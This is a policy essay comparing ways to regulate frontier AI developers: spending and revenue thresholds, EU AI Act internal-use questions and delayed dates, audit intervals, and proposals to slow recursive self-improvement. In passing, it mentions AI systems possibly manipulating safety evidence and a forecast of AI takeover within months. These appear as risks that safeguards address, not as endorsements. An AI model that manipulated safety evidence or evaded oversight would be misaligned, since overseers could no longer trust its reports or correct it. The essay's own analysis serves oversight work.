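The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such companies in the United States. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at maths and programming. It almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but a law covering OpenAI itself would still have applied to its work on o1-mini.

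Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Regulators could miss this danger if the law had them examine each model separately.

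Regulating the developer also avoids having to define what counts as a "new" model. Companies constantly fine-tune models, combine them and add tools, and a law that required a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and also report major decisions that can't wait for the next update.

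Basing duties on a developer's size also weakens the incentive to test models badly. A company already covered because of its size has less to gain from missing a dangerous ability, though it might still avoid tests that could trigger stricter duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. But they supervise the whole bank, because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. AI services are more like the bank's products, because their safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how the company responds to new attacks.

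Deciding to regulate developers does not settle what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Weak duties will achieve little even if they apply to the right companies. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

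### Objections to a developer test

A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. This is convincing for well-known American companies, but regulators would find it harder to check the accounts of a foreign developer that shared little with them.

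Like training compute, spending raises accounting questions. If a company buys chips in 2026 and uses them until 2030, a regulator has to decide which years to count the cost in and how to divide it between research and serving customers. These details matter less for the largest developers, whose spending is far above $1 billion by any reasonable method.

The strongest objection is that dangerous models may come from companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They think the largest developers would still need special oversight, since the newest risks would appear there first. They also recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

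Their approach works best if advanced AI remains expensive to develop. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could focus on a few large companies while progress depended on ever-larger pre-training runs, but sees growing evidence that this period is ending. If newer methods let many more developers build dangerous models, a developer test will still cover the companies at the frontier but will miss more of the dangerous models.

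### Four hard cases

The table applies three thresholds to difficult cases: the EU's 45 million users, California's $500 million in revenue and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in research spending.

| Case | Users | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful model used only inside a leading developer | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Powerful downloadable model | No reliable count | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
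| Powerful model from a small laboratory | Missed unless it becomes popular | Missed | Missed |
| Weak model from a large company | Covered if popular | Covered | Covered if the company spends enough |

The EU's reach criteria count registered users, so they don't work for downloadable models, which people may use without ever registering with the developer. Counting downloads isn't much better, because one copy might go unused while another runs a service for a million people. A developer that gives its models away may also have little revenue, so it could remain small under California's test even if its models were widely used. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so it would be a mistake to wait to see how many people use a model before imposing duties.

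The small laboratory is the hardest case for every index in the table. One that spent $4 million training a dangerous model and $60 million on computing over the year, with no revenue, would escape Michigan's test as well. CSIS notes that an earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with dangerous small developers, but the state would still have needed a new law to cover them as large developers.

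Covering a large company's weak model is a less serious mistake. A $2 million compliance bill is 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 20% for one that brings in $10 million. If millions of people use the weak model, duties concerning dependence and correlated failure may still be justified. The main drawback is that regulators have less time for more dangerous companies.

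### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act is unclear on whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question but finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal use. For example, a developer may be putting an AI system "into service" when its own staff in the EU start using it. The Act might also apply if staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad.

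All four readings require a connection to the EU. If staff in San Francisco used a model there and its output never reached Europe, the Act probably wouldn't apply, however dangerous the model was.

The Act's wording is clearer for AI systems than for the models inside them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act could cover a general-purpose model once its developer builds it into a system, such as an internal programming agent.

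Recital 97 of the Act supports both sides, though recitals explain the law and don't create duties. The recital, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's guidelines, as Freshfields summarizes them, treat a model as on the market if the company needs it internally to provide a product or service to others.

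The Act also has exceptions for research. One covers research and testing before a model enters service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this exception ends once internal deployment begins. Another covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Under Apollo Research's narrow reading, it wouldn't cover a model that helps build the company's next commercial product. The scope of this exception matters because developers increasingly use AI to speed up their own research.

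The case for covering the most powerful internal models is fairly strong, but a company could dispute it. California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by explicitly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Smaller developers don't have that duty, so a start-up with a dangerous internal model and little revenue could avoid it.

### Which index lasts longest?

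Inference scaling makes user numbers less informative, because one person may ask a chatbot a question each month while a business customer runs thousands of agents all day. Counting the computation spent serving customers would reflect this difference, though heavy use is still a poor sign of danger. A test based on the developer's size doesn't depend on how long a model works on each task. It would also cover a large company that ran hundreds of small models together, even if each model was below a training-compute threshold.

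Distillation matters more when the student model has a different developer from its teacher. A test based on developer size covers both models if a large company distils its own, but it may miss the student if a start-up trains it on outputs bought from the large company. A user threshold could cover that student later if it gained enough users.

Better algorithms affect a test based on developer size less than any other test, at least for the leading companies, which can spend what they save on more research. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Even if only a tenth of that went to research, it would come to almost $4 billion a year, far above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

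The same progress makes it easier for newcomers to stay below the threshold. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year and the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.4 million in three years. A newcomer would also need to pay staff and run some experiments, but it could copy methods that the leaders spent billions developing. It could build a model as dangerous as one of today's without reaching Michigan's threshold of $5 million, California's of $500 million or Ball and Ramakrishnan's of $1 billion.

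## When do calendar dates work, and when do they fall behind?

A regulator can tie a duty to a calendar date without measuring anything. If it ties the duty to compute, test scores, users or revenue, it has to measure that quantity and may measure it badly. Lawmakers and companies use dates to set when a duty starts, how often it recurs and when it ends.

Developers can plan for a date years ahead, and they can't change it by choosing a different way to build a model. A recurring date also makes a company retest its models when nothing seems to have changed. Cheaper tokens and better tools can make a model more dangerous without any new training, and a test every six months could catch this.

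A date can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones, so a rule tied to a date needs another measure to determine which models it covers. Whoever picks the date also has to guess, among other things, how fast AI will advance and how long officials will take to prepare the rules.

### How the AI Act's dates moved

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Many of them concern "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or as part of regulated products such as medical devices. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. Under the original law, these duties would have started in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products.

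Companies can show that they comply with the law by following official technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

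In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once enough standards or other guidance existed. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the Commission would first have had to decide that the standards were adequate. The duties would then have started six months later for sensitive uses and 12 months later for products. In case that decision came late or never, the proposal set final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

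This approach assumed that the Commission would judge readiness promptly and fairly, and that companies could finish preparing in six or 12 months. Companies would not have had to comply before they knew what compliance involved, and the duties could also have started early if the standards bodies had caught up. But companies couldn't tell when to be ready. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing, because nobody knew when the guidance would arrive, when the Commission would decide or whether the proposal would pass.

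Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made the final deadlines the starting dates. The table shows the main dates after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawmakers signed in July 2026.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
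| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The two approaches may not have differed much in practice. Under the Commission's version, the duties for sensitive uses would have started early only if the Commission had made its decision before June 2027. That was far from certain, because only one standard had been finished by October 2026.

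Fixed dates depend on the standards being ready in time. The regulation's introduction tells the Commission to make sure they are, but if they are late, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to change the dates again. The last change took eight months. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for sensitive uses would have started, so a cautious company had to spend months preparing for the original deadline.

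The certainty of a date therefore depends on lawmakers' willingness to keep it, and after one postponement companies may expect another. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, which a later start does not fix.

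### Why general-purpose models kept their dates

The amendment didn't change the starting date of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

These models have no official standards either. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

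A missing standard is not always a good reason to postpone a duty. General-purpose models have relatively few developers, and most of those have large legal and technical teams, so a code of practice may be enough for them. High-risk systems come from a much wider range of companies, including small ones that need detailed instructions more.

### Getting in before the deadline

Companies can't alter a rule's starting date by changing their training methods, but they can release a product before that date. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was already on the EU market when the duties started, unless the system's design later changes significantly.

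If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but the exemption for systems sold to other buyers has no end date.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep old designs, because a major redesign would make the duties apply even if it made the system safer. This matters most for products that rarely change, since a company that overhauls its online service every few months would soon lose the exemption anyway.

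### How often should a company report?

The intervals in current policies and bills range from a month to a year.

| Duty | Interval |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's analysis of an unusually risky internal model | Within 30 days of recognising the risk |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Outside audits in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft | Within a year of enactment, then every 6 months |
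| Outside audits in Illinois | Every year |
| Reviews of safety frameworks in state laws and the federal draft | At least every year |

A longer interval between tests leaves more time for careful work. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and left them less time to improve their methods.

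The drawback is that the information gets old. Each risk report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes out six months later, readers may by then be relying on a seven-month-old description.

The 30-day rule is meant to fill this gap. It applies when Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those it has publicly analysed. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed.

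But the 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion, not when staff start using the model. If the company took two months to decide, the public could wait three months for the analysis. A law could avoid this by counting from the first internal use, though the company would then have less time to find out what the model could do.

The federal draft would also let the government order an extra audit between the six-monthly ones after a serious incident or a substantial modification to a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Under that definition, a much stronger model might not count if only the company's staff used it. Auditors might still have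 to update their findings if a model turned out to have unexpected capabilities, but they would first have to learn about those capabilities.

The later FRONTIER Act would vary the interval with the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with the law. For very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, an outside organization would also continuously assess how well they managed catastrophic risks. The assessors would submit results every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

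### How much progress fits between two dates

The same interval can contain very different amounts of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then over m months it grows by a factor of

G^(m/12)

Anthropic's policy uses 9× as an example of one year's growth, and 81× as an example of a year at twice that speed, because two years of growth (9 × 9) then happen in one.

| Interval | Growth at 9× a year | Growth at 81× a year |
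|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 3 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 12 months | 9× | 81× |

At the slower rate, a developer's effective compute would triple between six-monthly audits. At the faster rate, it would grow ninefold, and the regulator would have to audit every three months to keep growth between audits to 3×. With yearly audits, effective compute would grow 9× between audits at the slower rate and 81× at the faster one.

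A ninefold increase in effective compute is well above the fourfold increase after which Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment, though it doesn't make a model nine times as dangerous.

Under a rule of that kind, a test falls due each time effective compute grows by a factor of k, and the time between tests in months is

m = 12 × ln k / ln G

Effective compute takes 7.6 months to grow 4× if it grows 9× a year, and 3.8 months if it grows 81× a year. A test every six months would come before the 4× step at the slower rate, but more than two months too late at the faster one. Calendar dates are still much easier to enforce, because anyone can see that a report is overdue, while outsiders can rarely check a company's effective compute.

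Regulators can't keep shortening the interval between audits, because a good audit takes time. If an audit is published four months after the date it describes, the developer's effective compute will have roughly doubled by then at a growth rate of 9× a year, and more than quadrupled at 81×. Starting audits more often wouldn't shorten that delay. A regulator could instead require quick automated tests every month or two and a full audit twice a year, though quick tests settle fewer questions, as Anthropic found in biology.

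### Which duties can keep a fixed interval?

Calendar dates work for duties that depend mainly on how a company runs itself. For example, a safety framework describes who makes decisions about releases and how the company responds to incidents. Once a year is often enough to review these arrangements, even if models improve twice as fast. The parts of a framework that define dangerous capabilities will go out of date sooner. The federal draft, which closely follows the state laws on this point, would require developers to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, but they could still wait a year before checking whether a change was needed.

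The AI Act's high-risk duties should also hold up fairly well, because a job applicant needs protection from an unfair hiring system whether the model behind it is weak or strong. Effective compute would grow about 19-fold during the 16-month delay for sensitive uses, assuming growth of 9× a year. The delay leaves people unprotected for longer, but it doesn't make the duties much less useful.

For incident reports, the speed of the harm matters more than the speed of AI progress. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California and the federal draft generally allow 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Even at 81× a year, effective compute grows only about 1.2× in 15 days. But stolen model weights could spread worldwide in an afternoon, which is a good reason for the shorter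 deadlines.

Calendar dates are least suited to tests for dangerous capabilities, because the results can change completely between two dates. They are also poorly suited to reports on powerful internal models, especially models that help with AI research and could speed up progress before the next report is due. For both duties, a fixed interval is safest as a maximum, with an earlier test or report whenever a company starts using a much stronger model.

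### Rules that expire

The Great American AI Act would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. This was a compromise after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a much broader ten-year ban.

The draft's safety duties would also end after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Since the first audit could come as late as a year after enactment, a developer might undergo only four or five audits before the requirement expired.

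An expiry date makes sense for the limit on state laws. If effective compute grew 9× a year, it would grow 729-fold in three years, so lawmakers can't know whether the federal rules would still be adequate. If they weren't and Congress failed to agree on new ones, the states could act again once the limit expired.

An expiry date makes less sense for the safety duties, because they would lapse if Congress deadlocked, perhaps just as models became much more dangerous. States could pass new rules, but until they did, companies might have no federal or state duties covering frontier models.

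The FRONTIER Act sets time limits on emergency orders to restrict a model. A provisional order would end after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the government could renew a final order only if it made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Short limits suit such a drastic measure because they keep an order from outlasting the danger that justified it.

The AI Act has a safer arrangement for powers that lawmakers expect to need for longer. The Commission's power to change the Act's compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the member states object. Ordinary safety duties could work the same way, giving lawmakers a regular chance to end them without the risk of letting them lapse by accident.

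## Should rules watch the speed of progress itself?

Anyone who writes a fixed threshold or testing interval into a rule has to guess how fast AI will advance. The guess gets much harder if AI speeds up AI research. A better model helps researchers build its successor sooner, and the successor helps them even more, so each generation could take less time than the last. Tests spaced closely enough in January might miss a whole generation of models by December.

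Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Some companies and lawmakers now want rules that respond to it, either by imposing a duty when AI advances unusually fast or by slowing the advance itself.

### Anthropic's doubled-rate threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company's models can cross it in two ways.

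One way for the models to cross the threshold is to be capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, regardless of the speed of progress. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, an AI workforce costing $5 billion would count.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

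Progress has to be double both the expected rate and the historical rate, so the threshold is twice the higher of the two. Including the expected rate avoids a false alarm when progress speeds up for a reason the company had planned for, such as a much larger data centre. Including the historical rate avoids one when progress only returns to a pace that people once reached unaided.

But a company that expects very fast progress sets itself a higher threshold. The policy isn't entirely clear on whether the expected rate should exclude AI's contribution. If a company included that contribution and kept expecting more of it, progress could accelerate for years without ever reaching twice the expected rate.

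Above this threshold, the safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry are among the most demanding in the policy. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by major states couldn't misuse or steal its models, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around the internal rules. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the safety evidence. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest and includes logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and having outsiders review its risk reports.

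### Why twice 9× is 81×

In an example of a normal year from a footnote in the policy, training compute grows 3× and algorithms become 3× better, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81×.

It would be easy to assume that twice 9× is 18×. But if effective compute grows by a factor of G in a year, the speed compared with the baseline is

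speed = ln G / ln 9

For G = 18 this gives 1.3, so progress is only about 30% faster than normal. For G = 81 it gives exactly 2.

According to the same footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. More productive research speeds up improvements in algorithms but not the growth of compute. If algorithms improved twice as fast (9× a year instead of 3×) and compute still grew 3×, the combined gain would be 27× a year instead of 9×. That is only 1.5 times the normal speed, because 27 = 9^1.5.

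Doubling researchers' output probably wouldn't double the speed at which algorithms improve, because researchers also need chips for their experiments and tend to make the easiest discoveries first. As an illustration, if the speed of algorithmic progress grew with the square root of research output, doubling that output would make progress about 1.4 times as fast.

| Research output | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Speed |
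|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Doubled | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Quadrupled | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Nine times normal | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On these numbers, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers nine times as productive before the company crossed the threshold through better algorithms alone. AI could therefore double or triple the output of a company's researchers and still leave the company well below the threshold. The policy acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

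### Is progress already speeding up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the longest public record. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Doubling that rate would mean about 28 points a year.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The two models came out 67 days apart, and at the trend rate, scores would have risen about 2.6 points in that time. The actual gain is equivalent to 27 points a year, nearly double the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later, so the jump wasn't limited to one company.

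Two models are still too few to establish a rate. Epoch has published a margin of about 2.5 points in either direction for similar models. If each score here could be off by that much, the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, or from 0 to about 54 points a year.

The index also can't identify causes. The best scores had already started to rise almost twice as fast after April 2024, when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. A rule based only on speed might have counted that as a sign of self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold would have counted it only if AI's own work had plausibly caused much of the change.

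This episode also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If AI made no significant contribution to research until 2026, the baseline is the fastest unaided rate, about 14 points a year. If AI was already contributing significantly in 2024, the baseline is the slower rate before then, and the trend since is already close to double that rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at a possible cause. It estimates how often the company's agents completed staff-assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

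These figures show that AI is doing more of the research, but not how much faster the research is going. If all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, and agents did 46% of it instantly, the researcher would finish in 54% of the time, a speed-up of 1.9×. The actual speed-up could be smaller, because checking the agents' work takes time, or larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Researchers also choose what to hand over, so the percentage could rise because they got better at picking suitable tasks, or stay flat because they started handing over harder ones.

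METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic comes closer to addressing the question in the company's policy, because confidential records could help separate AI's contribution from other causes. But it covers only one company, and the public can't see most of the key evidence.

Even so, METR's report led many forecasters to reconsider their predictions, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, though many others are sceptical. The new forecasts show how seriously people took the report, but they aren't independent evidence that progress has sped up.

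### Late, and in the company's hands

A change in the rate of progress takes time to detect. If the index began to rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, the best score would pull ahead of the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. The gap would have to reach about 5 points to rule out measurement error, which would take more than four months. At 81× a year, effective compute would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

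Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay because the company can act on what it expects, without waiting for the scores. But those expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

The company also has the best data. It may use its strongest models internally for months before anyone else can score them, so the start of an acceleration may not appear in public data. Crossing the threshold requires very costly safeguards, which gives the company a reason to choose a high baseline or attribute the extra speed to something other than AI.

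Such an explanation is often partly true, because AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips while they automate their research. If compute growth rose from 3× to 9× a year and algorithmic growth did the same, effective compute would grow 81× a year, but half of the acceleration would come from chips. People could then disagree about whether AI's share was "substantial".

Anthropic requires only that AI was plausibly the cause. This is a sensible standard for a company that wants early warning, because proof might come too late for it to respond. It would be a weak basis for a legal penalty, though, because honest experts could easily disagree about what is plausible.

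The rate of progress also can't replace a capability threshold. AI that improves at a steady pace can still become dangerous, and a company that makes no further progress may already have a dangerous model.

### Amodei's speed limit

Other proposals try to limit the speed of progress without measuring it, an idea that gained support during 2026. In July, over a thousand employees of AI companies called for a way to control the pace of development, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined them in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for slowing down partly because progress has been much faster since about that summer.

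*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon.

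Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

Such a wait has a stronger effect as progress speeds up. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 60-day wait still leaves its researchers about four months with the newest one. If it finishes one every two months, they always work with the previous generation, and if it finishes one every month, they are two generations behind. The regulator doesn't have to calculate a rate or prove what caused it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

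The wait still depends on a measure of capability, because someone has to decide which models are significantly better. A company could make ten small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait. The law would also have to cover unfinished models, since a company might otherwise use a nearly complete one for research before the wait began.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls the delay an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer over time.

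The exception for safety work is reasonable, but it is hard to decide which work should qualify. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable. Researchers could honestly describe much useful work as safety research.

### How much time would a wait buy?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much a waiting period would delay several milestones. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

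| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The figures agree fairly well, but they come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

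Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland supports the wait as a good first step and sees some value in companies practising it, but wants a longer one. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping.

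Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this postponement, though longer than the 14-day wait, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues in the meantime. If Lifland's model is roughly right, a small restriction on every generation delays dangerous capabilities more than a large one that applies once.

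### Limiting the share of compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing progress by limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their example, the limit cuts that share from 66% to 20% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%.

The accounting has four steps. First, the company logs everything it runs, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It then converts the totals into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so that an hour on a chip twice as fast counts as two.

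It then classifies training stronger models, testing new algorithms and generating training data as capabilities research. It also counts work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, closing a gap left by the 14-day wait. If the company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute that produced them counts too.

The third step is to publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company didn't count as capabilities research. Finally, an outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could get past simple checks, but that stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

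A regulator could see these figures within weeks, long before any change showed up in test scores. But limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities research doesn't limit the amount. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, then 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one after about ten months. The company would then be using as much compute for capabilities research as before the limit, with better algorithms and stronger AI assistants. To keep progress slow, the regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chip-hours instead.

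In September, Amodei suggested limiting research compute, but he now prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, he prefers this because it rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute limit only slows them down. Lifland prefers compute limits. He doubts that anyone can yet reliably judge whether a powerful model is safe, so decisions to block one would be contested. A compute limit doesn't require that judgement, though companies would no doubt dispute what counted as capabilities research.

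### What Congress is considering

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have AI models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bill would no longer override stronger state laws. The government might be able to block a model for speeding up research dangerously, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

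Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal with self-improvement directly. The bill would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

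A limit on the growth of capabilities would need a reliable measure of speed, which is hard to get because the measurements are noisy and delayed. A limit on inputs could use accounts like those Dean and Larsen propose.

Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a stricter bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. A ban avoids the question of how fast is too fast. But companies already use AI in much of their research, so the law would have to define exactly which uses count as self-improvement, and a researcher could be prosecuted for misjudging whether a use was legal.

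Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months. In that time, effective compute would grow 27-fold at a rate of 9× a year, or 729-fold at 81× a year. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model, so until the rest of the act took effect, the government could stop a dangerous model but couldn't set a pace for the industry.

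## Can measures be combined, and who should revise them?

Compute, test results, user numbers and revenue each miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. A lawmaker can use several measures together, but whether this reduces the errors depends on how the rule combines them.

### "And", "or" and sequences

An "and" rule covers only models that meet every condition, while an "or" rule covers any model that meets at least one. California's heavier duties follow an "and" rule, applying only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

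Suppose two measures each miss 20% of dangerous models and needlessly cover 30% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 20% | 30% |
| Both measures ("and") | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| At least one measure ("or") | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |

In practice the errors often overlap. If both measures miss exactly the same dangerous models, the "or" rule also misses 20%, and the second measure adds nothing. Compute and revenue probably miss many of the same models, because a start-up that distils someone else's model may use little compute and earn little revenue. Compute and capability tests probably miss fewer of the same models, since a test can catch a model that took little compute to train.

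A rule can also apply its measures in sequence, using a cheap one to decide which models must take an expensive test. The strictest duties then apply only to models that cross the first threshold and fail the test. If the first measure catches 80% of dangerous models and the test catches 90% of those, the sequence catches 72% of dangerous models. The regulator can raise that figure by lowering the first threshold, which is practical as long as models that cross it only have to take a test.

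Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

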